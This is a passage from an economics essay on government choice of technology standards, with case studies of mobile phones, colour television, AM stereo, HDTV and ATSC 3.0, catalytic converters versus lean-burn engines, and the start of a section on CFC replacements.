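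Suppose each firm is worth 100 when they share the old technology and 140 when they share the new one. If they have separate designs and only one firm succeeds, they will still agree to share the result, but the successful firm can demand better terms. Say that it ends up worth 150 and its rival 130. Each firm thinks its rival has a 30 per cent chance of success. Leaving aside research costs and discounting, a firm's own success is then worth the following:

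| | If the rival fails (70%) | If the rival succeeds (30%) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standard | 140 instead of 100 | 140 either way | 28 |
| Separate designs | 150 instead of 100 | 140 instead of 130 | 38 |

With a shared standard, each firm expects to benefit from the other's work and so does less of its own, which economists call free-riding. In the model, the firms may therefore prefer to keep separate designs until one of them succeeds, and agree on a standard only then.

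This result holds only if the immediate loss from having two designs and the difference in profits between a firm that is ahead and one that is behind are both small. Otherwise the firms may already be doing too much research to take business from each other. Customers gain only if their interests are close enough to the firms', which in the model means that a second design adds little to the cost of serving each customer. Cabral and Salant accept that a mandate may otherwise be better for customers.

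They also concede that it is extreme to assume that firms share every improvement. Patents let the owner of an improvement charge for it even within a common standard, as happened with GSM.

Qualcomm developed CDMA outside Europe's GSM mandate, and code division then spread to 3G. Three of the five 3G radio standards that the ITU approved in 2000 used it, including Europe's own WCDMA. If every country had required GSM, engineers would have had no commercial CDMA networks to learn from.

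The details fit the model less well. If 3G is the new technology, the firms should have agreed on one standard as soon as somebody had developed it, but the industry ended up with two. An earlier draft, Cabral and Salant (2008), treats 3G as the old technology and 4G as the new one. That is closer to what happened, because the industry later united behind LTE. But LTE grew out of a shared standard, where the model would predict weaker research.

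Qualcomm was not the only source of the idea either, as Europe's rejected wideband design shows. CDMA came into commercial use outside Europe partly because American operators were free to choose it and partly because Korea required its operators to use it. The technology survived because different governments made different decisions. Such variety is possible even if every country imposes a single standard, as long as they do not all impose the same one.

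## Choosing too early or too late in television and radio

European ministers picked GSM before anyone had bought a digital phone. Governments have often chosen broadcasting standards at worse times, when the public already owned millions of receivers or when a much better technology was only a few years away.

In *Some new standards for the economics of standardization in the information age* (1987), David argued that a modest subsidy or purchase can decide which variant wins while a technology is new. This narrow policy window closes as people buy equipment, and officials cannot easily tell how long it will stay open. They have this influence when they know little about the rivals, which David called the blind giant's quandary. He called the people who bought a losing variant angry orphans. These buyers find fewer and fewer suppliers to support their equipment, and they may press the government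 for protection or compensation.

Network effects make this worse, as Farrell explains in a passage quoted in *Invisible Hands Versus Invisible Advisors* (Greenstein, 1994). People who keep their old mousetraps are no worse off when somebody invents a better one, but when millions of computer users move to a new, incompatible operating system, those who stay with the old one lose much of the benefit of their network. Some would say early buyers deserve their large influence over the winning standard because they run this risk, but Greenstein replies that this doesn't settle whether society ends up with a good technology.

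To follow David's advice and keep its options open, a government may have to help lagging variants so that none becomes entrenched too soon. Engineers can also make the choice matter less by building converters between rival systems, which David called gateway technologies. *Paul A. David* (Guinnane and Wright 2023), a memoir of his life and work, gives the example of the rotary converter, which let alternating-current and direct-current electrical systems work together. David and a co-author found that its timing was critical to the form American electricity supply took.

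### What waiting is worth

Suppose a government must choose between two variants, one worth 100 to the country and the other 60, without knowing which is which. At the start it can only guess. After three years it has a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly, so the choice is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60, or 88, on average. But by then some people have bought the variant that the government will reject, and moving them to the other one costs 5.

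| Year of choice | Chance of choosing correctly | Expected value before moving users | Cost of moving users | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 3 | 70% | 88 | 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 90% | 96 | 30 | 66 |

Waiting three years is worthwhile, but waiting six is not. The three-year wait gains only 3, so it stops being worthwhile if the country loses more than 1 for each year without a standard.

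Now suppose people buy equipment twice as fast, so that the cost of moving them reaches 5 after 18 months and 30 after three years. The best date to choose then comes earlier, whether officials learn from a test programme or from watching what people buy. If they learn from a test programme that runs at its old pace, they have about a 60 per cent chance of being right after 18 months. The choice is worth 79 then and 58 after three years, so they should choose at once. If they learn from watching what people buy, they also learn twice as fast, and the best date moves from three years to 18 months.

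The government can also change the figures. A converter that cut the cost in year six from 30 to 10 would raise the value of choosing then to 86 and make year six the best of the three dates. Better testing would do more, since choosing in year three would be worth 91 if officials could be 90 per cent sure by then.

### Helping the variant that is behind

Buyers may have good reasons to avoid a lagging variant, so supporting it can seem perverse. In *Standards battles and public policy*, Cabral and Kretschmer examine this policy by adding a government to Arthur's model, in which buyers arrive in random order. One variant suits most buyers better, but the government does not know which. It sees only sales and can step in once to direct some purchases.

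A government that cares only about present users should support the leader, because each new buyer then benefits the larger group. If it cares only about future users, it should support the laggard with enough purchases to halve the leader's advantage.

To see why, suppose that 55 per cent of buyers prefer the better variant, and that a lead of ten sales produces lock-in. One variant is eight sales ahead. Let *r* be the ratio of the minority to the majority, 0.45/0.55. The chance that the leader is the better variant is then

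1 / (1 + *r*⁸) = 83 per cent

If the better variant is *k* sales ahead, its chance of winning is

(1 − *r*¹⁰⁺ᵏ) / (1 − *r*²⁰)

where *k* is negative if it is behind. The following table compares doing nothing with buying four units of the laggard.

| | Better variant wins if it is the leader | Better variant wins if it is the laggard | Overall chance that the better variant wins |
|---|---|---|---|
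| No intervention | 99% | 34% | 88% |
| Government buys four of the laggard | 96% | 71% | 92% |

Helping the trailing variant does little harm if the leader is better, because the leader will usually win anyway. If the worse variant is ahead, the help doubles the chance that the better one will overtake it.

Cabral and Kretschmer also find that the patient government should wait until the leading variant is about to be locked in, because it has the most information then. This is less useful as advice, because real officials don't know when lock-in is near, and waiting does no harm in the model only because the government ignores present users. They suggest that the best policy for a moderately patient government may be to favour neither variant. No one owns the variants in their model, so no firm lobbies for one or sells it at a loss.

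Governments sometimes help a trailing product by buying it. In the 1970s the US Air Force ordered about sixty tanker and cargo aircraft. Boeing's proposal was the clear favourite on technical grounds, but the Air Force bought a military version of McDonnell Douglas's DC-10. Cabral and Kretschmer note that this prolonged the DC-10 programme, but do not claim that the Air Force intended to preserve competition.

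### Colour television, 1947 to 1953

The American broadcaster CBS developed a colour system that showed red, green and blue images in rapid succession through a spinning disc. The FCC rejected an early version in March 1947 because it thought the technology was not ready. Very few Americans owned a television at the time, so an incompatible standard would have left almost nobody with a set that could not show the new broadcasts.

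When the FCC approved a later version in October 1950, Americans owned millions of black-and-white sets that couldn't show the new broadcasts, even in black and white, without an adapter. RCA, which made television sets and was working on a compatible colour system, challenged the decision in court. It lost in the Supreme Court in 1951, but manufacturers had kept selling black-and-white sets during the case.

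CBS began commercial colour broadcasts in June 1951, when hardly anyone could watch them. It stopped in October after the government asked it to halt production of colour sets to save materials for the Korean War. In December 1953 the FCC replaced the CBS standard with a compatible one, which an industry committee had developed largely from RCA's work.

The 1950 decision had some evidence behind it, since CBS had shown better colour than RCA in the earlier demonstrations. But the FCC gave too little weight to the sets people already owned. There were already too many of them to impose an incompatible system cheaply, and it was still too early to see how good a compatible one could be. The reversal in 1953 was easy mainly because CBS had sold so few colour sets. If it had sold a million, the FCC would have faced a million owners angry that their sets had become obsolete.

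Cabral and Kretschmer use colour television to illustrate when a government should be patient. Television was already a success and had no likely substitute, so whatever standard emerged would serve many future viewers. The 1953 standard did last, and full-power American stations used it until June 2009.

### AM stereo and the cost of not choosing

The FCC took the opposite approach to stereo sound on AM radio. In 1980 it provisionally selected a system from the electronics firm Magnavox, and rival developers attacked the agency's evaluation. In March 1982 the FCC gave up choosing and let stations use any of the competing systems.

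Stations then had to buy equipment without knowing which signals their listeners' radios would decode, and manufacturers had to build radios without knowing which signals stations would send. Greenstein writes that potential users of a network may "sit on the fence" until others commit, and lists AM stereo as a historical example. David adds that each potential user hopes someone else will pay to make equipment compatible. These problems can justify a public standard even when officials are unsure which variant is best.

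The AM stereo contest narrowed to two systems, from Motorola and the smaller firm Kahn, but neither could drive the other out of the market. Congress eventually ordered the FCC to choose, and the FCC did so in 1993, adopting Motorola's. By then most listeners had moved to FM for music. The FCC had chosen a single stereo system for FM in 1961.

An earlier decision would probably have put more AM stereo radios into homes and cars. It is much less clear that this would have kept people listening to AM, because FM also sounded better for other reasons. The same eleven years of uncertainty could have done far more harm to a new technology that people badly wanted.

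### High-definition television in Japan and Europe

Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, began research into high-definition television in the 1960s. By the 1980s it had developed a system called MUSE, which fitted a picture with about twice the usual number of lines into a satellite channel. Receivers processed the picture digitally, but the broadcast signal was analogue. Engineers generally believed that a fully digital high-definition signal would need far too much spectrum.

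In 1986 Japan sought international approval for its high-definition studio standard. European governments blocked it, partly to protect their own manufacturers, and funded a rival called HD-MAC. HD-MAC was also an analogue signal with digital assistance, designed to let viewers move gradually from existing European systems.

In June 1990 the American firm General Instrument announced a digital system that could fit high-definition television into an ordinary American channel. It compressed the signal by avoiding sending the same information twice. When most of the picture stays the same from one frame to the next, for instance, the transmitter can send mainly the changes. A digital signal could also carry several ordinary programmes instead of one high-definition programme, which appealed to broadcasters who doubted that viewers would pay for a sharper picture.

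European governments abandoned HD-MAC in 1993. Japan had begun regular MUSE broadcasts in 1991 and continued them until 2007, years after introducing digital high-definition television. Japanese viewers therefore had high-definition programmes long before Americans did, but they had to buy expensive sets, and NHK had to keep broadcasting to those sets after better technology arrived.

Both governments can fairly be criticised for tying their industrial policy to one design while the underlying technology was changing quickly. They could not reasonably have been expected to predict in 1986 what General Instrument would announce in 1990, but computer chips were becoming cheaper and more powerful every year. That was a reason to expect digital methods to improve, even if nobody could say when they would be good enough.

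### The American contest

The United States started later. In 1987 the FCC set up an advisory committee to compare proposals for what it then called advanced television. Nearly all the proposals were analogue.

The installed base mattered again in the choice of a high-definition television standard. Greenstein, citing a 1992 study by Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro, reports that many observers wanted a signal that existing colour sets could receive, even if compatibility meant a worse picture, because they considered those sets too expensive to abandon. The FCC instead protected viewers by deciding in 1990 that stations would broadcast high-definition programmes on a second channel while continuing their ordinary service on the first. Engineers could then design the new signal without making it fit the old sets, though stations would need twice as much spectrum during the changeover.

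Laboratories tested the competing systems in 1991 and 1992. When the committee reviewed the results in February 1993, four digital systems and one analogue system, a version of MUSE, remained. It dropped the analogue system but found no clear winner among the digital ones. Rather than go through another round of tests, the remaining competitors agreed that May to combine their designs. The FCC adopted most of the resulting standard, known as ATSC, in December 1996, and regular broadcasts began in 1998.

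The contest raised the chance of choosing correctly before viewers had bought anything. The merger meant that none of the remaining firms had to write off its work. Cabral and Kretschmer describe the American approach to both phones and high-definition television as letting market forces decide, but that description fits phones much better. In television, the government set the rules of the contest, had the entries tested and imposed the result.

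Luck played a part, because General Instrument announced its digital system just in time to enter. If the FCC had run the same contest two or three years earlier, it would almost certainly have chosen an analogue system, even with equally careful testing. The contest helped because it allowed a late entry and because no American agency had already spent heavily on an analogue design.

It later became clearer that the standard also handled echoes and moving receivers less well than the method European engineers chose, which spreads a digital signal's data over thousands of narrow carriers. In 1999 the American broadcaster Sinclair asked the FCC to allow the European method as well, and the FCC refused. Testing several entries had not guaranteed that the best method would be among them.

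When full-power stations finally turned off their analogue signals in 2009, the government offered each household two $40 coupons towards converter boxes, which let old sets show digital broadcasts. This was David's gateway remedy, and the public paid part of the cost so that owners of old sets would not become orphans.

### Who gains from delay

Delay is also a policy choice, and it often benefits firms already in the market, because people keep buying the existing technology while a government studies the alternatives. RCA's lawsuit over colour television shows that a firm can profit from delay even if it loses the case. American broadcasters also stood to gain from a long inquiry into high-definition television. They asked for one in 1987, when the FCC was considering giving unused television channels to two-way radio, and they could argue that they would need those channels for high-definition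 broadcasts.

David acknowledged much of this in his earlier essay on technology policy. Postponing a standard can encourage more research, but it slows the use of technologies that depend on compatibility. The market may still settle on a standard of its own, possibly a poor one. Buyers may also wait if they expect rapid improvement to make current products obsolete. A government that announces a long search for something better may therefore discourage people from buying existing products, including the rivals it hopes to learn about.

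A firm with a large lead can also use the time to strengthen it. Greenstein notes that large suppliers gain less from compatibility with small rivals than the small rivals do, and may try to block converters between their systems. Refraining from choosing will not be enough to preserve several variants in such a market. The government may have to support the smaller ones or require the leader to allow connections. Either measure requires a good deal of knowledge about the industry, even though the government held back from regulating because it was uncertain.

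Lock-in does not by itself justify intervention, since a market can settle permanently on a good variant. David argues in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence, the lasting influence of early events on later outcomes, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a market to fail. A government considering a delay should therefore have some reason to think that a better variant exists or is likely to appear soon.

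### The move to ATSC 3.0

American television is now changing standards again. The new standard, ATSC 3.0, uses more efficient compression and the many-carrier type of signal that the FCC declined to allow in 2000. Televisions built only for the first digital standard cannot receive it.

In November 2017 the FCC allowed stations to adopt ATSC 3.0 voluntarily, provided they kept broadcasting in the old format. Stations did not get a second channel this time, so they have had to share channels, with one station in a city carrying several stations' old broadcasts while another carries the new ones. Viewers keep their service, but sharing leaves little capacity for the better pictures and extra services meant to attract them to the new standard.

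The FCC did not require manufacturers to include ATSC 3.0 tuners either. LG, one of the largest makers of televisions, left them out of its American sets for 2024 after losing a patent case. Broadcasters and manufacturers are in much the same position as their predecessors were with AM stereo, except that the old service works well and there is only one new standard. They do not know when, or whether, everyone will switch to it.

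In February 2025 the National Association of Broadcasters asked the FCC to require stations in the 55 largest markets to complete the move to ATSC 3.0 by February 2028, and the rest by February 2030. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents electronics manufacturers, opposed compulsory tuners because they would raise the price of televisions. In October 2025 the FCC proposed to let each station decide when to end its old broadcasts. That would free capacity sooner, but without a common date viewers with older sets could lose their channels one at a time.

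## Catalytic converters and the lean-burn engine

Governments had less reason to impose a single variant for exhaust controls than for television, because cars with different controls can share the same road, while a television must be able to decode the signal it receives. The United States, Japan and eventually the European Community limited exhaust emissions and let each carmaker decide how to comply. Nearly every new petrol car in all three ended up with the same device, the three-way catalytic converter. Its main rival, the lean-burn engine, was expected to use less fuel but could not easily meet strict limits on one pollutant.

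### Why the mixture of air and fuel matters

Regulators were concerned with three pollutants in petrol exhaust. Hydrocarbons are fuel that has not burned completely. Carbon monoxide forms when the carbon in the fuel burns with too little oxygen. Nitrogen oxides form when the heat of combustion makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine.

Cleaning up the first two means adding oxygen to them, while cleaning up nitrogen oxides means taking oxygen away. An oxidation catalyst, also called a two-way catalyst, does only the first job. A three-way catalyst does both, partly by letting carbon monoxide take the oxygen from nitric oxide:

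2CO + 2NO → 2CO₂ + N₂

A three-way catalytic converter works only if the engine burns almost exactly the right mixture. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) puts the ideal at 14.7 parts of air to one of petrol by weight. A richer mixture, with more fuel, leaves too little oxygen to deal with the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. With a leaner mixture, the carbon monoxide reacts with spare oxygen instead of with the nitrogen oxides, which pass through. Carmakers solved this by putting an oxygen sensor in the exhaust. A small computer reads the sensor and keeps correcting the fuel supply.

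A lean-burn engine takes in more air than it needs to burn its fuel, about 22 per cent more at an air-to-fuel ratio of 18 to 1. This saves fuel and reduces carbon monoxide, and a very lean mixture also burns at a lower temperature, so it produces less nitrogen oxide. But the exhaust always contains spare oxygen, so a three-way catalyst cannot remove the nitrogen oxides that remain. The engine can use only an oxidation catalyst, so its prospects depended largely on how strictly governments limited nitrogen oxides.

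### The American limits

In 1957 the American carmakers' joint research group called the oxidation catalyst the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons, but warned readers not to expect it on cars soon. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979) describes California's attempt to speed up the adoption of exhaust controls. The state had decided to require them within a year of certifying that practical and affordable ones existed. In March 1964 the carmakers told the state that they could not install any before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalysts from outside suppliers. By August the carmakers had found that they could fit their own devices, none of which were catalysts, to 1966 models.

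In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls. The settlement forbade them to share their research on the subject. Vinsel writes in *Establishing the State of the Art* that this ban created an information vacuum.

Congress set the limits itself in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970. Cars of the 1975 model year had to emit at least 90 per cent less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than the rules for 1970 models allowed, and 1976 models had to make a similar cut in nitrogen oxides. The limits were 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. They were technology forcing, since no car on sale could meet them. The Act did not require any particular device. Senator Edmund Muskie, its chief sponsor, acknowledged that Congress was asking industries to do "what seems to be impossible at the present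 time".

The Act also allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to postpone the limits by one year if manufacturers had tried in good faith and the technology was still not available. One senator called this provision an escape hatch. Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, to study whether the technology was available.

The rules on petrol were less neutral. Refiners added lead to petrol to raise its octane rating, but lead ruins catalysts. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, recounts that from 1974 the EPA required drivers of new cars with catalytic converters to use unleaded petrol. When the agency assessed catalysts in 1972, it already expected petrol with very little lead to be available. Carmakers could still choose another design, but the government had removed the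 biggest practical obstacle to catalytic converters.

### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

Five manufacturers asked for a postponement in the spring of 1972, and the EPA gathered data on 500 test cars. Only one car had met the limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, and none had been driven the required 50,000 miles, according to the D.C. Circuit's later ruling in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, adjusted the results for differences in fuel, ageing and maintenance. He concluded that the firms had not shown the technology to be unavailable and refused the delay.

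The National Academy of Sciences had reported in January that the technology was "not available at this time". It thought the larger manufacturers might still succeed if drivers could replace worn catalysts and buy suitable fuel, and if regulators averaged the emissions of production cars. Ruckelshaus considered this consistent with his decision. In February 1973 the court told him to reconsider. It agreed that he could rely on a forecast, but said he had to show that his method was reliable and recognise that wrongly refusing a delay could do more harm than wrongly granting one.

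Most of the evidence came from firms with something to gain. Engelhard announced in 1972 that one of its catalysts had met the 1975 limits for 50,000 miles. Ford objected that Engelhard had used specially purified petrol and had not followed the official driving cycle. Engelhard also told the EPA that Chrysler had dropped it as a supplier for contradicting Chrysler in public, which Chrysler denied. These disputes at least gave the EPA a second opinion from people who understood the technology.

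The Academy's new report, in February 1973, was harsher about catalysts, calling them "most disadvantageous with respect to cost, fuel economy, maintainability, and durability" (quoted in Zhu, Takeishi and Yonekura, 2006, *The Timing of Technological Innovation*). The Academy preferred a Honda engine that needed no catalyst.

By the time of the second hearings, in March, catalysts had improved. Six General Motors cars had completed 50,000 miles, and three of them still met the limits. The U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) reproduces Ruckelshaus's new, deliberately cautious estimates. He estimated that General Motors could meet the limits on at least 93 per cent of its sales, Ford on 55 per cent, American Motors and International Harvester on 26 per cent, and Chrysler on none. The industry-wide figure was 66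 per cent.

Ruckelshaus worried more about mass production. Carmakers would need over ten million catalysts in the first year, and nobody had made them on close to that scale. Two suppliers of catalysts and their parts gave the same warning as the carmakers, and theirs was harder to discount because a delay would reduce their own sales. Ruckelshaus also accepted that diesel, rotary and Honda-style engines could meet the limits, but said the industry could not switch to them in time.

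On 11 April 1973 he granted the one-year delay and set temporary limits, with stricter ones for California, which had about a tenth of the market. All the figures are in grams per mile:

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National limits for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Original limits for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Temporary national limits for 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
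| Temporary California limits for 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

Ruckelshaus said he tightened California's limit on carbon monoxide "in order to insure that catalysts are used" there. He wanted every manufacturer to learn to produce them on a small scale first. Honda and Mazda could still sell their own engines in the state, but he had set the limit so that conventional engines would need catalysts.

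He expected most models in the rest of the country to manage without catalysts in 1975. Instead, 81 per cent of new American cars had an oxidation catalyst that year, according to the National Research Council. General Motors fitted one to every car, including small models that could have met the limits without it. Before catalysts, engineers had reduced emissions by adjusting the engine in ways that wasted fuel. With a catalyst to clean the exhaust, they could tune the engine for economy again. This mattered to General Motors, which had the worst fuel economy of the American manufacturers. It had also invested heavily in catalysts and wanted to use them.

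The large number of catalysts in the first year suggests that Ruckelshaus overestimated the production risk. But under the looser limits, a firm that ran short of catalysts could still have sold many of its models without them.

*Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005) is a case study of the 1970 amendments. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares them with a 1969 mandate for airbags, which had a very different result. Gerard and Lave argue that the way an agency carries out such a rule strongly affects whether the technology develops and spreads. The hearings support this. After the refusal in 1972, carmakers ordered machinery and built factories for catalysts they had not finished designing. They would have had much less reason to do so if Ruckelshaus had granted the delay at the first request.

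### From two-way to three-way

Congress postponed the final limits in 1974, and in 1975 the EPA added another year because it feared that catalysts would emit dangerous amounts of sulphates. That danger never materialised. In 1977 Congress delayed the original hydrocarbon limit until 1980 and set the nitrogen oxide limit from 1981 at 1.0 gram per mile instead of 0.4. Zhu and colleagues write that the whole country met the original limits only in 1994.

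The limit on nitrogen oxides mattered most to Chrysler, which had developed a lean-burn engine with electronic spark timing. The engine could meet the limits of the mid-1970s without a catalyst, and Chrysler asked Congress to keep the nitrogen oxide limit at 3.1 grams per mile. But California was tightening its own limits, and federal ones were likely to follow. Chrysler cut the number of 1976 cars due to get the system from 200,000 to 65,000. Some observers attributed the cut more to uncertainty about the rules than to technical problems.

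The supplier Universal Oil Products proposed a three-way catalyst in 1973. In early 1975 a General Motors vice-president still called it "a theoretical possibility". On 2 June 1976 California's air regulators announced that a Volvo with a three-way catalyst had met even the original American limits, after allowing for 50,000 miles of wear. Engelhard had made the catalyst, and the German firm Bosch had made the oxygen sensor. The car emitted 0.17 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, less than half what the 1970 Act would have allowed. It also used less fuel than the dirtier Volvos then on sale in other states, because it no longer needed the engine adjustments that had held down nitrogen oxides.

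American carmakers had fair objections. The Volvo had a four-cylinder engine and expensive fuel injection, its sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles, and its catalyst used a lot of rhodium, a scarce metal. But Congress was then considering abandoning strict control of nitrogen oxides, and Dexter thinks the Volvo probably helped keep the limits as tight as they were. Volvo, with high Swedish costs and a small share of the American market, had more reason than General Motors to try something new. The share of new American cars with three-way catalysts or fuel injection rose from 5 per cent in 1980 to 69 per cent in 1981, when the stricter limits took effect.

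### Honda's engine and the Japanese limit

Honda called its engine CVCC, for compound vortex controlled combustion. Each cylinder had a small extra chamber containing a rich mixture, which a spark could light easily. The flame then shot into the main chamber and ignited a mixture too lean to burn reliably from a spark alone. In December 1972 the EPA certified that the engine met the 1975 limits, which carmakers had called impossible.

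Honda took this route because its founder believed in preventing pollution inside the engine, the company was behind its rivals in catalysts, and it made so few models that changing its engines was relatively cheap. The design worked less well for other carmakers. It reduced power and fuel economy, and even Honda's small car needed delicate tuning to pass the test. It also could not cut nitrogen oxides by 90 per cent. The engine therefore showed that the 1975 limits could be met, but larger cars might still have trouble and the nitrogen oxide limit might still be out of reach.

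Japanese politicians and newspapers often overlooked the difference. In 1972 the government had adopted limits equivalent to the American ones, though the two countries used different tests. The limit for nitrogen oxides was to be 0.25 grams per kilometre (0.4 grams per mile) from 1976. At a hearing in June 1974 the large carmakers said they could not comply and asked for a delay. Honda proposed a temporary limit instead, because an open-ended delay would have wasted the advantage its engine gave it.

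Seven of the largest cities, including Tokyo and Osaka, then had left-wing governments, and smog was one of the main things they quarreled about with the conservative national government. The cities set up a committee to question the carmakers. In October it reported that the industry could meet the 1976 limit or come close to it, citing Honda's engine.

Early in December the government's advisory council recommended a temporary limit of 0.6 grams and left the date for the 0.25-gram limit vague. A few days later the prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, resigned over a money scandal. His successor, Takeo Miki, had promised clean government and could hardly begin by giving way to the car industry. He told the council to reconsider, and on 27 December it decided that the 0.25-gram limit should take effect in 1978.

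In June 1977 Toyota began selling a car with a three-way catalyst that met the limit, and Nissan followed a month later. Volvo has a better claim to having developed the system first, although Zhu and colleagues credit the two Japanese firms. California announced Volvo's results a year before Toyota's car went on sale, and Californians could buy the Volvo by late 1976. Japan was the first country to make such a strict limit binding on all its new cars.

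Zhu and colleagues argue that Honda's engine, which later died out, hastened the technology that replaced it. The politics support this, because without Honda the committee could not have dismissed the large carmakers' objections so easily. But Toyota had been working on catalysts since the late 1960s, and oxygen sensors were improving anyway. The Volvo shows that engineers could reach the same result under American rules, so Japan's deadline probably hastened the technology by a few years at most. The deadline was also a gamble, because Miki's council set it before any carmaker had shown that it could comply, and Honda's engine, which had encouraged the public to expect success, could not have met the limit.

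### Britain's case for lean burn

Europe took up the question when three-way catalysts were already on sale in America. West Germany wanted strict limits soon, while Britain wanted limits that lean-burn engines could meet. Britain's environment minister, William Waldegrave, explained its reasons in a Commons debate (Hansard, 1986).

Waldegrave said that European cars were smaller than American ones and European petrol was more expensive, so the cost of a three-way catalyst and any extra fuel would be a greater burden on drivers. He argued that catalysts also deteriorated with use, while a lean-burn engine would stay clean for life because the improvement came from the engine itself. He conceded that lean burn did less to reduce hydrocarbon emissions, and expected many cars to need an oxidation catalyst as well.

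He put the cost of the three-way system at £500 to £800 for a large car, plus about £250 a year in extra fuel. For a medium-sized car, he expected lean burn with an oxidation catalyst to add about £125, compared with £500 for the three-way system.

The figure of £250 a year in extra fuel looks too high. A large car that did 25 miles to the gallon and covered 10,000 miles a year would use £760 of petrol at roughly £1.90 a gallon, so an extra £250 would mean using a third more. Volvo's car with a three-way catalyst had used less fuel than the models it replaced. A lean-burn engine could have used even less, but such a large gap would be surprising.

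Waldegrave also had industrial reasons. Austin Rover, the main British-owned carmaker, was recovering from years of trouble, and Ford had just invested heavily in lean-burn engines in Britain. Johnson Matthey, a British firm with a substantial share of the world market for catalysts but no home market, had the opposite interest. Waldegrave praised the firm's success but declined to help it.

In 1985 most of the Community's environment ministers had agreed on different limits for different engine sizes, in grams per test:

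| Engine size | Carbon monoxide | Hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides together | Nitrogen oxides alone | Earliest date for all new cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 2 litres | 25 | 6.5 | 3.5 | October 1989 |
| 1.4 to 2 litres | 30 | 8 | No separate limit | October 1993 |
| Up to 1.4 litres | 45 | 15 | 6 | October 1991 |

Most large cars would need three-way catalysts, which many already had in their American versions. The limits for medium-sized cars suited lean burn, because a manufacturer could offset more of one pollutant with less of the other. Governments could choose whether to apply these limits, and Britain said it would not impose any standard that required three-way catalysts.

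### The reversal of 1989

The ministers still had to settle stricter limits for small cars. In November 1988 they agreed on 30 grams of carbon monoxide and 8 grams of hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides combined, which lean-burn engines with simple catalysts could have met. The European Parliament wanted the American standard. If an absolute majority of its members rejected the ministers' position, the ministers could adopt it only by a unanimous vote. To avoid this, the European Commission proposed compulsory limits of 19 and 5 grams from 1993.

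In the 1989 Commons debate recorded in Hansard, the roads minister, Peter Bottomley, said Britain would support the new limits, although six months earlier the government had said it could not accept 5 grams. Bottomley admitted that "some ground is lost by putting lean burn on the back burner" and that the limits would mean three-way catalysts. British carmakers were content with the 1993 date as long as they did not have to meet another set of limits in 1991.

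Labour's Joan Ruddock attributed the change to the approaching European elections, in which the environment had become a major issue. That may be part of the reason, but the government was also likely to be outvoted. The Council adopted the stricter limits that summer, and two years later it extended similar ones to larger cars.

Bottomley's remaining objection was that three-way catalysts could increase carbon dioxide emissions. A catalyst cannot remove carbon dioxide, so a car's emissions of it depend on how much fuel the car burns. Ruddock replied that lean-burn engines were 20 per cent more efficient and cars with catalysts 18 per cent, a difference of only two points. Bottomley answered that she was crediting the catalyst with improvements that came from newer engines. His objection was reasonable, because a fair test would compare equally modern engines. But the government's own figure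 of £250 a year was no better supported than Ruddock's comparison.

### What the choice achieved

Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues find in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* that air pollution per mile from new American vehicles has fallen by more than 99 per cent since standards began in 1967. Catalysts account for much of this, but so do better fuel, electronic controls and several later rounds of limits. The figure covers only new vehicles. Total pollution fell by less because older cars stayed on the road and people drove more.

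The cost turned out to be bearable. Ruckelshaus's staff had expected the controls on a 1975 car to cost about $160 more than those on a 1973 model, including $57 for the catalyst. A report for the California Air Resources Board found that manufacturers' costs rose significantly both in 1975 and when three-way catalysts arrived, but car prices did not appear to rise by the full amount.

It is harder to say what drivers and the climate lost when lean burn fell out of favour. Honda gave up its CVCC engine in the 1980s and adopted catalysts. But in the 1990s several Japanese firms sold lean-burn petrol engines with a new kind of catalyst, which stores nitrogen oxides while the engine runs lean and removes them during short bursts of rich mixture. Sulphur in petrol damages these catalysts, and the rich bursts use some of the fuel that lean running saves.

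The lean-burn engines that Britain was defending in the 1980s had no storage catalyst. With only an oxidation catalyst, they would probably have failed the limits of the 1990s, especially in larger cars. Allowing more time for lean-burn development might have produced the storage catalyst sooner, but European cities would have had dirtier air in the meantime.

Europe did later use lean combustion on a large scale, in diesel cars. Diesel engines also run with excess air, so they cannot rely on three-way catalysts either, and European rules allowed them to emit more nitrogen oxides than petrol cars. Even so, many diesels emitted far more on the road than in official tests, and in 2015 Volkswagen admitted using software to cheat in those tests. Engineers can clean up lean exhaust, but the equipment is expensive and would have cost more than Waldegrave's £125.

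## Replacements for CFCs

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, governments agreed to cut back a named group of chemicals, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), without specifying what should replace them. This was nearly the opposite of the exhaust limits, which set a result for carmakers to reach and left them to find the device.

Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. CFCs do not burn, are barely toxic, and are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. Sunlight there breaks them apart, and their chlorine destroys the ozone that shields life on the ground from ultraviolet radiation. According to the IIR's *Review of CFC and HFC-free refrigerators worldwide*, until the early 1990s almost all household refrigerators used CFC-12 as the refrigerant, the fluid that carries heat out of the cabinet,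 and CFC-11 in the insulation.

### What the treaty fixed

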